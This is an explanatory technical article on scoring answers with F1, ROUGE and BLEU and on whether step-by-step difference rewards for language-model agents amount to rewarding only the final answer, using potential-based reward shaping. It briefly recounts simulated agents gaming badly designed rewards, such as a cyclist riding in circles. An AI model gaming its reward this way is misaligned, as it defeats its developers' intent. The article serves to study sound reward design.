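# Step-by-step rewards from changes in ROUGE, BLEU or F1, and whether they reduce to optimising the final answer

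## Scoring an answer against a reference and training a model by reward

A language model can reach an answer in several steps. A translation system may write a draft and then revise it, and a search agent (a language model that can query a search engine) may look up one fact and then another before it replies. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward behaviour more likely. When the training data include a reference answer, the ground-truth text for that task, the program can compute the reward from the number of words or word sequences that the model's answer shares with the reference. This overlap score, written M(a, y) for an answer a and a reference answer y, runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for a full match.

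Training usually rewards a model with this score once, for its final answer. An alternative is to reward the model after every step with the change in the score since the previous step. To judge this alternative, one needs to know what the scores count and how a training procedure uses a reward.

### Overlap scores

Token F1 is the simplest of the common scores, and search agents mostly train on it or on something close to it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, used it to grade answers to more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. They treated each answer as a bag of tokens, which here means a list of words that keeps track of repeats and ignores order. Two fractions follow from the bags:

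precision P = shared tokens / tokens in the answer

recall R = shared tokens / tokens in the reference answer

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value of either lowers it. If the texts share no tokens, F1 is 0. The formula simplifies to 2 × shared tokens / (answer length + reference length). *AutoSearch* (2026) applies this version to the answers a search agent gives partway through its work.

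In one SQuAD example, human annotators disagreed, with one answering "monsoon trough" and the other "movement of the monsoon trough". *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the standard preparation, which converts the text to lower case, then removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and surplus spaces. That leaves two tokens in the short answer and four in the long one, with two in common. If the long answer is the reference, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. Exact match, a stricter measure that gives 1 for an identical string and 0 for anything else, is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the usual rule is to keep the highest score.

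Implementations of F1 differ in small ways that change the score. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) converts text to lowercase and removes punctuation, but does not mention removing articles. If "the" is kept, the score in the monsoon example drops to 4/7, or 0.57. The same paper defines F1 on sets of tokens instead of bags, so a repeated word counts once.

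ROUGE is the standard family of scores for summaries. Lin's *ROUGE* defines ROUGE-N as recall over n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 is therefore the share of the reference's single words that appear in the answer. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the answer gives precision. ROUGE-L combines the two as F1 does, but with an adjustable weight. In the summarisation contests that used Lin's package, the weight was so large that only recall counted, so extra words did not lower an answer's score.

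Lin's example shows the difference between ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1. The reference is "police killed the gunman". For the answer "police kill the gunman", the longest common subsequence is "police … the gunman", which is three of the four words in both the answer and the reference, so ROUGE-L with equal weights is 0.75. For "the gunman kill police", the longest common subsequence is "the gunman", two of the four words, so ROUGE-L is 0.5. ROUGE-1 is 0.75 for both answers because both contain "police", "the" and "gunman".

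BLEU, the translation score, is older (2002) and works from precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, count the n-grams of the translation that also occur in a reference, for n from 1 to 4, and divide each count by the number of n-grams in the translation. They clip the counts, so that a word earns credit no more often than it occurs in any single reference. Without clipping, the translation "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect word precision against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the precision is 2/7. The score is then

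BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

where p_n is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n and BP is the brevity penalty. BP is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − reference length / translation length) if it is shorter. The penalty is there because precision alone favours saying very little. Papineni and colleagues give the absurd translation "of the", whose two words and single bigram all match a reference. The nearest reference has 16 words, so on that one sentence the penalty would be e^(−7), about 0.0009.

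Papineni and colleagues built BLEU for whole test sets, adding up the counts over hundreds of sentences before dividing. They knew that a product of four precisions is 0 if any of them is 0, but thought this would be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. It is common with single sentences. For example, "Police kill the gunman" shares three words and one bigram with its reference but no run of three or four words, so p_3, p_4 and therefore BLEU are all 0.

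Smoothing fixes this by replacing the zero counts with small positive numbers. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven methods. One adds 1 to the matches and to the totals for every n above 1. In the example, the four precisions become 3/4, 2/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and BLEU is 0.5. Another, from the toolkit of the US standards institute NIST, replaces the first zero count with 1/2 and the next with 1/4, which gives 0.35 for the same sentence. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) avoids the problem by using a different score, GLEU, as the reward for single sentences. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall.

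| Score against "police killed the gunman" | "police kill the gunman" | "the gunman kill police" |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1, articles removed | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-1, recall | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| BLEU, no smoothing | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU, add-one smoothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| BLEU, NIST smoothing | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GLEU | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Chen and Cherry also compared the smoothed scores with human rankings of individual translations into English. The rank correlation was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it, so using any smoothing mattered much more than the choice of method. When they used the scores to tune translation systems with a small set of adjustable features, no two variants differed significantly, including unsmoothed BLEU. That last result may not hold for a reward based on changes in the score, because unsmoothed BLEU stays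 at 0 until the answer contains its first matching run of four words, and no improvement before then changes the score.

### Training by reward

An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. It begins with a question or a source text. The model takes steps 1 to T, each of them a search or a revision, and at the end of step t there is an answer a_t. The answer before the first step is a_0, which may be a first draft, a guess from memory or an empty string. The policy, π, is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, given everything that has happened so far. (Strictly, a language model's actions are single tokens, and one step contains many of them. Thinking in whole steps is enough for most of what follows.)

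If step t brings reward r_t, the return of the episode is

r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

The discount factor γ, a number up to 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its size, and at γ = 1 the return is a plain sum of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models after their initial training on text, gives 1 as the common choice for language models. The reward-to-go from step t, G_t, is the same kind of sum, but it starts at r_t and leaves out earlier rewards.

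Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that high reward followed. The procedure lets the current model run through a batch of episodes, works out G_t for every step, and shifts the model's parameters θ in the direction

Σ_t G_t × ∇ log π(action t | everything before it)

The gradient term, ∇ log π, gives the direction to move the parameters so that action becomes more probable, and G_t scales the step. G_t leaves out rewards from before the action, since the action cannot have caused them.

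In this basic form the method is noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the updates push up the probability of every sampled action, with a larger push for good ones, and the difference emerges only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, can reduce this noise considerably. It leaves the average direction of the update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. Wu and colleagues used the mean score of 15 translations sampled for the same sentence as their baseline. The other common source is a critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward-to-go from any point in the episode. The advantage is the reward-to-go minus the baseline, which is positive if things went better than expected after the action and negative if they went worse.

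Most reward training of language models uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a critic to estimate each token's advantage, and stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value under the policy that produced the data. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps that limit but drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage for every token in that response. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step-by-step rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards.

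### One payment at the end, or one after every step

With a final-answer reward, r_T is M(a_T, y) and all earlier rewards are 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trains agents with GRPO, using five attempts per question, and compares three choices of M: exact match, token F1, and a version of F1 that gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer with no matching word. Token F1 gives near misses partial credit, while exact match scores them the same as completely wrong answers. But with F1 the agent still receives only one reward, after its last search.

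Suppose the question is where Marie Curie was born and the reference answer is "Warsaw, Poland". Before searching, the agent would answer "Paris, France", which has an F1 of 0. After a first search, it would answer "Warsaw" (0.67). A second search finds a page on the politics of the 1860s, and the answer becomes "Warsaw, Russian Empire" (0.40), which is historically defensible but matches the reference less closely. After the third search, the agent answers "Warsaw, Poland" and scores 1.

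The final-answer reward for this episode is 1. With γ = 1, the reward-to-go from each of the three searches is also 1, so without a critic the second search is reinforced as strongly as the other two. Sampling more episodes eventually corrects this, because searches like the second will also appear in episodes that finish badly, but longer episodes require more samples. This is the problem of sparse reward. A good critic would help, since its prediction should fall after a bad search, but sparse reward also makes a critic harder to train. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as a reason for not using one, noting that a critic that is accurate at every token may be hard to train when only the last token is rewarded.

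Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, start from the same complaint about search agents. Their remedy is to have the model answer the original question after each search, using only what it has found so far, and to grade that intermediate answer with the same function that grades the final one. The search then earns a reward in proportion to the improvement, on top of a reward for the final answer. Stripped of the weighting and the extra payment, the reward for step t is

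r_t = M(a_t, y) − M(a_{t−1}, y)

This is the difference reward, which lies between −1 and 1. In the Warsaw episode the three searches receive 0.67, −0.27 and 0.60, so the detour now gets a negative reward. Computing it requires only the reference answer the program already had and an answer to score at each point, without a trained judge or human labels for single steps.

The design is appealing because it seems to have the same goal as the final-answer reward while giving feedback more often, and the intermediate scores do cancel when the differences are summed. But a policy-gradient update uses the reward-to-go from each step, adjusted by a baseline and perhaps a discount, and the episode total is only one of those quantities. Is training a model on r_t then the same as training it on M(a_T, y)? "The same" could mean that both rewards favour the same policy in the end, or, more strictly,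 that they also update the model in the same direction during training.

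## Why the step rewards add up to the final score

### The intermediate scores cancel

Write M_t for the overlap score M(a_t, y). Without discounting, the difference rewards of one episode add up as follows:

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

= (M_1 − M_0) + (M_2 − M_1) + … + (M_T − M_{T−1})

= (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_T) − (M_0 + M_1 + … + M_{T−1})

= M_T − M_0

The scores M_1 to M_{T−1} appear once in each bracket of the third line, so they cancel, leaving only the last score and the starting score. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

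Suppose an agent's first guess scores 0.2, and the answers after its four steps score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The rewards are 0.6, −0.3, 0 and 0.3. They add up to 0.6, which is 0.8 − 0.2. An agent that went from 0.2 to 0.8 in one step and then stopped would also earn 0.6.

The algebra works for F1, ROUGE, BLEU or any other number that a program can compute from an answer, and a training batch can mix episodes of different lengths. The model also can't gain extra reward by spoiling an answer and then repairing it, because the reward it loses when the score falls equals the reward it gains when the score recovers.

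The goal of training is to maximise the average return over many episodes, which here is the average of M_T minus the average of M_0. If training does not affect the starting answer, as with a fixed first draft, the average of M_0 is the same for every policy. The policy with the best average final score is then best under both the difference reward and the final-answer reward, even if the returns themselves differ.

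### Potential-based shaping

This is a special case of an older result. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. Carelessly chosen rewards can change it for the worse. Klassen's (2016) seminar slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

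Klassen illustrates the problem with a short track. Each move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal adds 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a forward move scores 2 and a backward move scores -1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1, and the agent can repeat it forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every backward move, the round trip loses 2, and the agent again does better by heading for the goal.

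The general form of this repair uses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. A state here means everything that matters about the situation at one moment: the question, the steps so far, the current answer, and whether the episode has ended. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward R. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and the other way round. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other kind of change can make a suboptimal policy look best in some task, so a designer who knows nothing more about the task has no other safe choice.

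The proof takes a few lines. Let Q*(s, u) be the expected return from taking action u in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, u) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, u′) ]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over the next action u′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

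Q*(s, u) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, u′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal action values for the new reward are therefore the old ones minus Φ(s). In any given state that is the same amount for every action, so the action with the highest value stays the same. (With γ = 1 the proof needs two more assumptions: every policy eventually reaches an end, and Φ is zero there.)

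Klassen adds that the same shift holds for the value of any policy, not just the optimal one. This matters for language models because training rarely finds the optimum. If a policy falls 0.05 short of the best return under the shaped reward, it also falls 0.05 short under the original reward.

The difference reward fits this theorem with γ = 1. Take the final-answer reward as R, so that R is M_T on the last step and 0 before. Let Φ be the overlap score of the current answer while the episode is running, and 0 once it has ended. This is the choice that Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, made for BLEU. For a step before the last, R + F is

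0 + M_t − M_{t−1}

and for the last step it is

M_T + 0 − M_{T−1}

Both are the difference reward. In the example the parts are:

| Step | Score before | Score after | Final-answer reward | Shaping term | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

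The shaping terms add up to −0.2, which is minus the starting score. On the last step, the shaping term subtracts the unfinished answer's score of 0.5, and the final-answer reward adds 0.8 for the finished answer. The same text can therefore have a potential of 0.5 if the agent keeps working on it and 0 if the agent submits it.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens in episodes that stop. If U is the original return of an episode with N steps, the return with shaping is

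U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The term Φ(s_0) does not affect which policy is best, because the agent has not yet acted when the episode starts. But the agent's actions determine the final state, so Φ(s_N) can change which policy is best.

Grześ gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent that starts one move away from both, at a potential of 0, should choose the second. With shaping, the first ending gives 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at every ending, including the last state of an episode stopped by a step limit, removes the problem.

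Suppose a search agent uses up its searches without submitting an answer, and the developer wants to score that as 0. The last reward should then be 0 − M_{T−1}. If the program leaves out this reward, the agent's rewards still add up to M_{T−1} − M_0, even though it never submitted an answer.

Some proofs of the theorem don't require the final potential to be zero because they assume that episodes never end. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's progress score as Φ. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. But the paper's numerical check uses a task that ends after two moves. The best policy is worth 0.9 without shaping and 0.9 − 1 + 0.9² = 0.71 with Φ = 1 in every state, so the last potential is still in the sum. The best policy was the same for all four potentials tested,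 but the task has only one ending. Episodes of a few searches can end with many different answers, so the infinite-length argument does not guarantee that shaping leaves their best policy unchanged.

*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps the last potential when training agents on long computing tasks, such as repairing a corrupted data warehouse. A strict checker gives a reward of 1 for a complete solution, and a potential between 0 and 1 measures how much of the work is correct. The untouched workspace has a potential of 0, so the return is the checker's reward plus 0.25 × Φ(s_T). Hu and colleagues keep the last potential because they train with GRPO, which uses only the differences in return between attempts at the same task. With a 5% chance of success and eight attempts, all eight fail in 66% of groups. If the last potential were zero, those failed attempts would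 all have the same return, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

This changes the objective, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A successful attempt still earns more than any failed one (1.25 against at most 0.25), but a policy that succeeds less often can have a higher average return. Suppose policy A succeeds 10% of the time and its failures end with an average potential of 0.9, while policy B succeeds 20% of the time and its failures end at 0.1. A's average return is 0.33 and B's is 0.27, so training favours A, even though it succeeds half as often. By their calculation, such a reversal can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. With overlap scores there is less reason to accept this change, because the final-answer reward already gives partial credit. Two wrong answers with F1 scores of 0.3 and 0.6 get different rewards even without Φ.

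### Why the discounts must match

If the return discounts later rewards by γ per step, the shaping term has to contain the same γ. The potential Φ_t is added in the reward for step t and subtracted in the reward for step t + 1. The return discounts the subtracted term by one more factor of γ because it comes a step later. The γ in γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) scales the added term by the same factor, so the two cancel.

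With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards in the example are 0.52, −0.35, −0.05 and 0.30, and their discounted sum is 0.383. The discounted final-answer reward is 0.9³ × 0.8 = 0.583, and subtracting the starting score of 0.2 gives the same 0.383. Plain differences discounted at 0.9 add up to 0.549. The extra 0.166 comes entirely from the intermediate scores, because a tenth of the score after each step except the last stays in the sum, discounted for delay.

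*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a version of the theorem that suits language-model agents. The potential depends on the whole transcript so far instead of a compact state, the episode has a fixed number of turns, and the potential after the last turn is zero. With matching discounts, an action's value under the step rewards equals its value under the outcome reward, multiplied by a positive discount factor, minus the potential of the transcript so far. The factor and the potential are the same for every action available at that turn, so the best action stays the same.

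They also state a condition that any step-by-step reward must meet to be safe, whether or not it comes from a potential. At every point in every possible transcript, the actions that are best for the step rewards must be among the actions that are best for the outcome. This is hard to check directly for a hand-designed reward, but the algebra guarantees it for a reward that comes from a potential.

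### A constant gap between the two objectives

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves the result in the form that applies most directly to the difference reward. It studies the harness of a language-model agent, the software around the model that decides whether it should next retrieve something, check its work, revise or submit. An episode has H steps and earns a quality score G at the end. The potentials Φ_0 to Φ_H can differ from step to step, Φ_H is zero, and there is no discounting.

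Summing the shaped rewards of one episode gives G − Φ_0(s_0), by the same cancellation as before. Averaging over episodes gives

J_Φ(π) = J_G(π) − C

where J_G(π) is the average quality that policy π achieves, J_Φ(π) is its average shaped return, and C is the average potential of the starting state. C does not depend on the policy. For the difference reward, G is M_T and C is the average starting score. If every episode began from the answer in the running example, C would be 0.2.

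A constant gap is a stronger result than a shared best policy, because it keeps the order of all policies. If one policy beats another by 0.03 on the final-answer reward, it also does so on the difference reward. A given language model can't represent every possible policy, so training can at best find the best one it can represent, which is the same for both rewards. The model also has no access to the reference answer during an episode, while Φ depends on it. The Bellman proof compares actions in states that contain the reference, as if the policy had access to it. The averaging proof doesn't need this assumption, since it only adds up the rewards from each episode.

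Yi and Song contrast this with a bonus for a type of action. In their example, submitting at once earns 1, while checking first leads to a bad result that earns 0. A bonus of more than 1 for checking gives it the higher total reward, because no later reward cancels the bonus. In their experiments, they set all potentials to zero and train on final quality alone, so they do not test whether shaping speeds up learning.

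### The average update is the same

The stricter question was whether the two rewards also push the model in the same direction during training. For the difference reward, the reward-to-go that weights action t telescopes too:

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T = M_T − M_{t−1}

With the final-answer reward, G_t is M_T for every step. In the example the weights are:

| Step | Its own reward | Reward-to-go, difference reward | Reward-to-go, final-answer reward |
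|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 |

An action's weight is the final answer's score minus the score of the answer just before that action. Step 2 lowered the score by 0.3, but its weight is 0 because the later steps made up the loss. Step 3 didn't change the score, but it still has a weight of 0.3.

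The weights in the last two columns differ by M_{t−1}, and that score is already known when the model chooses action t. It is therefore a baseline, and subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. To see why, let h be everything before the action, and let b(h) be any number that depends only on h. The average contribution of b(h) to the update is

Σ_u π(u | h) × b(h) × ∇ log π(u | h)

= b(h) × Σ_u ∇π(u | h)

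= b(h) × ∇1 = 0

The second line uses the identity π × ∇ log π = ∇π. The third uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove this result for any baseline computed from the states and actions before the current action, such as the score of the previous answer. The result also holds token by token, since M_{t−1} is known before the model writes the first token of step t.

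This example shows how different weights give the same average. Suppose the current answer scores 0.5. The model is equally likely to choose search A, which leads to a final score of 0.8, or search B, which leads to 0.4. Let θ be a parameter that makes A more likely when it increases. Its gradient term is +0.5 when the model picks A and −0.5 when it picks B.

Final-answer reward: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

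Difference reward: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × (−0.1) × 0.5 = 0.1

Under the final-answer reward, an episode that picks B makes B more likely, and training relies on episodes that pick A to outweigh it. The difference reward makes A more likely after either kind of episode. The average update is 0.1 in both cases, so any advantage of the difference reward must come from less noisy updates or a critic that learns more easily.

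If the procedure uses an exact critic, even the single updates are the same. Before step t, a critic for the final-answer reward predicts some value V, and a critic for the difference reward should predict V − M_{t−1}. Subtracting each prediction from its own reward-to-go gives M_T − V both times. Schulman and colleagues show that the advantage does not change under shaping in general, because the potential shifts the value of every action and the value of the state by the same amount. Real critics are not exact, so the two rewards can lead to different updates.

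### What the equivalence requires

Each of these conditions does some work in the derivation:

- **No discounting, or matching discounts.** With γ below 1, plain differences leave a part of every intermediate score in the return.
- **Signed and unclipped differences.** A fall in the score has to cost as much as an equal rise earns. If the program replaced the −0.3 in the example with 0, the total would be 0.9 for an improvement of 0.6.
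- **One metric and one reference throughout.** Each intermediate score appears in two neighbouring rewards, and it must have the same value in both, as it does in the design of Zhang and colleagues. Keeping the highest score over several acceptable references is fine as well, since that is still one fixed function of the answer. Switching from one reference to another partway through is not.
- **A starting score that the policy cannot influence.** If the model being trained writes the first answer, and training also adjusts how it writes it, the average of M_0 is no longer a constant, and a worse first answer leaves more room for improvement.
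- **Credit by full reward-to-go.** Each action needs the sum of all rewards from its own step to the end. If the update for step 2 used only that step's −0.3, training would discourage a temporary dip even when it was the way to a better final answer. Generalised advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, has a setting λ that gives later rewards less weight. At λ = 1 it adds no bias however poor the critic is, while below 1 it does unless the critic is exact.

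The gradient result also assumes that the current policy generated the episodes and that the update is the basic one, without the limits and normalisation that PPO and GRPO add.

The two rewards are equivalent only in terms of the overlap score M, which is not the same as the quality of the answer. In the difference reward, M serves as the potential of an unfinished answer, and even large errors there don't change the objective because they cancel. But M is also the reward for the finished answer, where its errors remain, so training on either reward would push the agent from "Warsaw, Russian Empire" towards "Warsaw, Poland".

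## What changes when the same total is paid in steps

A reward at the end of an episode still reaches the earlier steps, because it is part of their reward-to-go. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this to explain why a single final reward works so well when developers train models on human preferences. Difference rewards therefore don't give feedback to steps that would otherwise have none. The average update is also the same, so these rewards can only change how much individual updates vary and how quickly a critic learns.

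### Noise in the updates

The weight on step t is M_T under the final-answer reward and M_T − M_{t−1} under the difference reward. The variance of the second is

Var(M_T − M_{t−1}) = Var(M_T) + Var(M_{t−1}) − 2 Cov(M_T, M_{t−1})

This is smaller than Var(M_T) only if the covariance is more than half of Var(M_{t−1}), which means that an answer scoring 0.1 higher than another before step t has to finish more than 0.05 higher on average.

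Two hypothetical agents each have a score of 0.2 or 0.6 before the step and a final score of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with the possible values equally likely at each point. One agent builds on its answer, so 0.2 leads to 0.3 or 0.5, and 0.6 leads to 0.7 or 0.9. The other discards its answer and starts again, so its final score is independent of the earlier one.

| | Builds on its answer | Starts afresh |
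|---|---|---|
| Var(M_T) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Var(M_{t−1}) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cov(M_T, M_{t−1}) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Var(M_T − M_{t−1}) | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Subtracting the previous score removes four fifths of the variance for the first agent and nearly doubles it for the second.

The comparison assumes that training already subtracts the average weight, as most methods do in some form. Without any baseline, the noise depends on the average squared weight (if the gradient terms are about equally large for all actions). That average is 0.41 for the final-answer reward. For the difference reward, it is 0.05 with the first agent and 0.13 with the second, which starts afresh. The difference reward then helps even the second agent, but only because it makes the weights smaller, and subtracting the constant 0.6 from the final-answer reward would reduce the figure further, to 0.05. The difference reward always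 subtracts all of the previous score, while a learned baseline can adjust how much it subtracts, which should be all of it for the first agent and none for the second.

Much of the correlation probably comes from the questions, because an easy question tends to have a high score both before and after a step. If the baseline is the mean of several attempts at the same question, it already removes that part. The difference reward can then reduce the noise further only if attempts that are ahead of others at the same question midway also tend to finish ahead. At step 1, subtracting the starting score doesn't change the variance if that score is fixed. Subtracting the previous score usually reduces the variance more at late steps, because the answer has less time left to change.

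In translation, splitting the reward into steps had too small an effect to matter. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained models without a critic and gave them either one BLEU reward at the end or the change in BLEU after every word. They ran each setting at least five times. The average test scores with the single reward and the per-word rewards were, respectively, 27.22 and 27.23 for English to German, 34.46 and 34.47 for English to Chinese, and 24.70 and 24.72 for Chinese to English. Adding a learned baseline changed the per-word scores by between −0.04 and +0.02. Their explanation is that a trained translation model puts most of its probability on a few similar sentences, so even one sample represents the average well and there is little noise to remove. Reinforcement learning of either kind also improved these models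 by only 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU, which left little room for a difference to show.

### A head start for the critic

Critics usually use temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the next reward plus the critic's prediction for the step after. With a final-answer reward, only the last step's target contains a real reward. All earlier targets consist of the critic's predictions, so correct information moves back one step at a time.

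The episode from the previous section, with scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, shows the effect. Suppose the critic starts by predicting 0 everywhere, sees this episode repeatedly, and replaces each prediction with its new target. The table shows the sum of its errors over the four steps.

| Passes over the episode | Total error, final-answer reward | Total error, difference reward |
|---|---|---|
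| 0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both critics need four passes to get every prediction right, but the one with difference rewards is closer from the start. Its initial prediction of 0 further change amounts to predicting that the final score will equal the current one, while the other critic initially predicts a final score of 0. The size of this advantage depends on how well the current score predicts the final one. For an agent that starts from scratch, a critic that began with the average final score as its prediction would do better.

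Real critics are neural networks that learn through small updates from many different episodes. Most receive only the policy's input, which doesn't include the reference, so they can't compute the current overlap score, whereas the difference reward subtracts that score exactly.

The other effect comes from λ in generalised advantage estimation, which reduces the influence of later rewards. Implementations usually apply it per token. At λ = 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later enters the advantage directly with a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, and the rest of its influence has to come through the critic's value estimates. If the critic is poor, a final reward barely affects the early steps, while a reward at the end of the current step still affects that step. A λ below 1 also biases the advantage estimate when the critic is not exact.

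### Scoring every prefix of a translation

The difference reward for text goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues, who used it to help train a critic. Their recurrent networks translated one word at a time, so each word was a step and the intermediate answer was the translation so far. They scored each prefix against the reference and used the change in score from the previous prefix as the reward. The model didn't have to produce any extra answers.

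For the reference "police killed the gunman" and the translation "police kill the gunman", the translation's four prefixes have token F1 scores of 0.40, 0.33, 0.57 and 0.75, with articles kept. Each word's reward is the change in score, so the rewards are 0.40, −0.07, 0.24 and 0.18, and the wrong word "kill" gets a negative reward immediately.

Bahdanau and colleagues used BLEU instead, and started all n-gram counts from 1 so that short prefixes would not score zero. They also multiplied the score by the reference length, which gives long sentences more influence on the average. This factor is constant within a sentence, so the intermediate scores still cancel.

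Two networks trained together. The actor read the German sentence and wrote the translation. The critic read the reference translation, followed the actor's words, and predicted for every word in the vocabulary how much reward would follow if that word came next. The actor's update then used these predictions in place of the observed reward-to-go:

Σ_t Σ_w ∇π(w | words so far) × Q(w)

where w runs over the whole vocabulary and Q(w) is the critic's prediction. This cuts noise, because the update no longer depends on which word the actor happened to sample or on how the rest of the sentence turned out. But any error in the critic goes straight into the update. The quality of the critic matters much more here than in a method that uses it only as a baseline.

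Bahdanau and colleagues trained the critic by temporal differences. To keep this learning stable, they had to compute the critic's targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic and sample translations from a slowly updated copy of the actor. They also penalised predictions that varied widely between words, because the critic tended to overrate rare words. Before training the actor and critic together, they trained the actor on reference translations, then held it fixed while they trained the critic on its output.

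They tested these parts by changing one at a time on IWSLT 2014, a dataset with about 153,000 German-English sentence pairs. The table gives the best BLEU score from the first ten passes through the data, with the model always choosing its most probable next word.

| Setting | Training BLEU | Validation BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 33.73 | 23.16 |
| Whole score paid at the end | 32.74 | 22.61 |
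| No slow copy of the actor | 32.90 | 22.88 |
| Penalty on varied predictions three times as large | 32.40 | 22.48 |
| No penalty on varied predictions | 27.41 | 20.55 |
| Critic trained without temporal differences | 23.20 | 16.36 |
| No slow copy of the critic | 9.59 | 8.14 |

BLEU was 0.55 higher with step rewards than with the whole score given at the end. Bahdanau and colleagues call such gains moderate. Tripling the penalty lowered BLEU by slightly more than 0.55. The table has one number per setting and no measure of spread between runs. Bahdanau and colleagues also note that some of the validation scores would still have improved with longer training, so the gap may reflect training speed rather than final quality. In a second task, restoring sentences with randomly replaced letters, they found that step rewards slightly improved a policy-gradient method that used observed returns,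 but they gave no figures.

The step rewards matter less to the paper's main results than the critic does. On the IWSLT test set, ordinary training reached 19.33 BLEU, the actor-critic method reached 21.66, and using the same critic only as a baseline for observed returns reached 22.24. On a larger English-French dataset with more than 12 million examples, where both critic-based methods also kept some ordinary training, actor-critic scored higher than the baseline version, at 30.85 compared with 29.83.

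### The same total, per step or at the end

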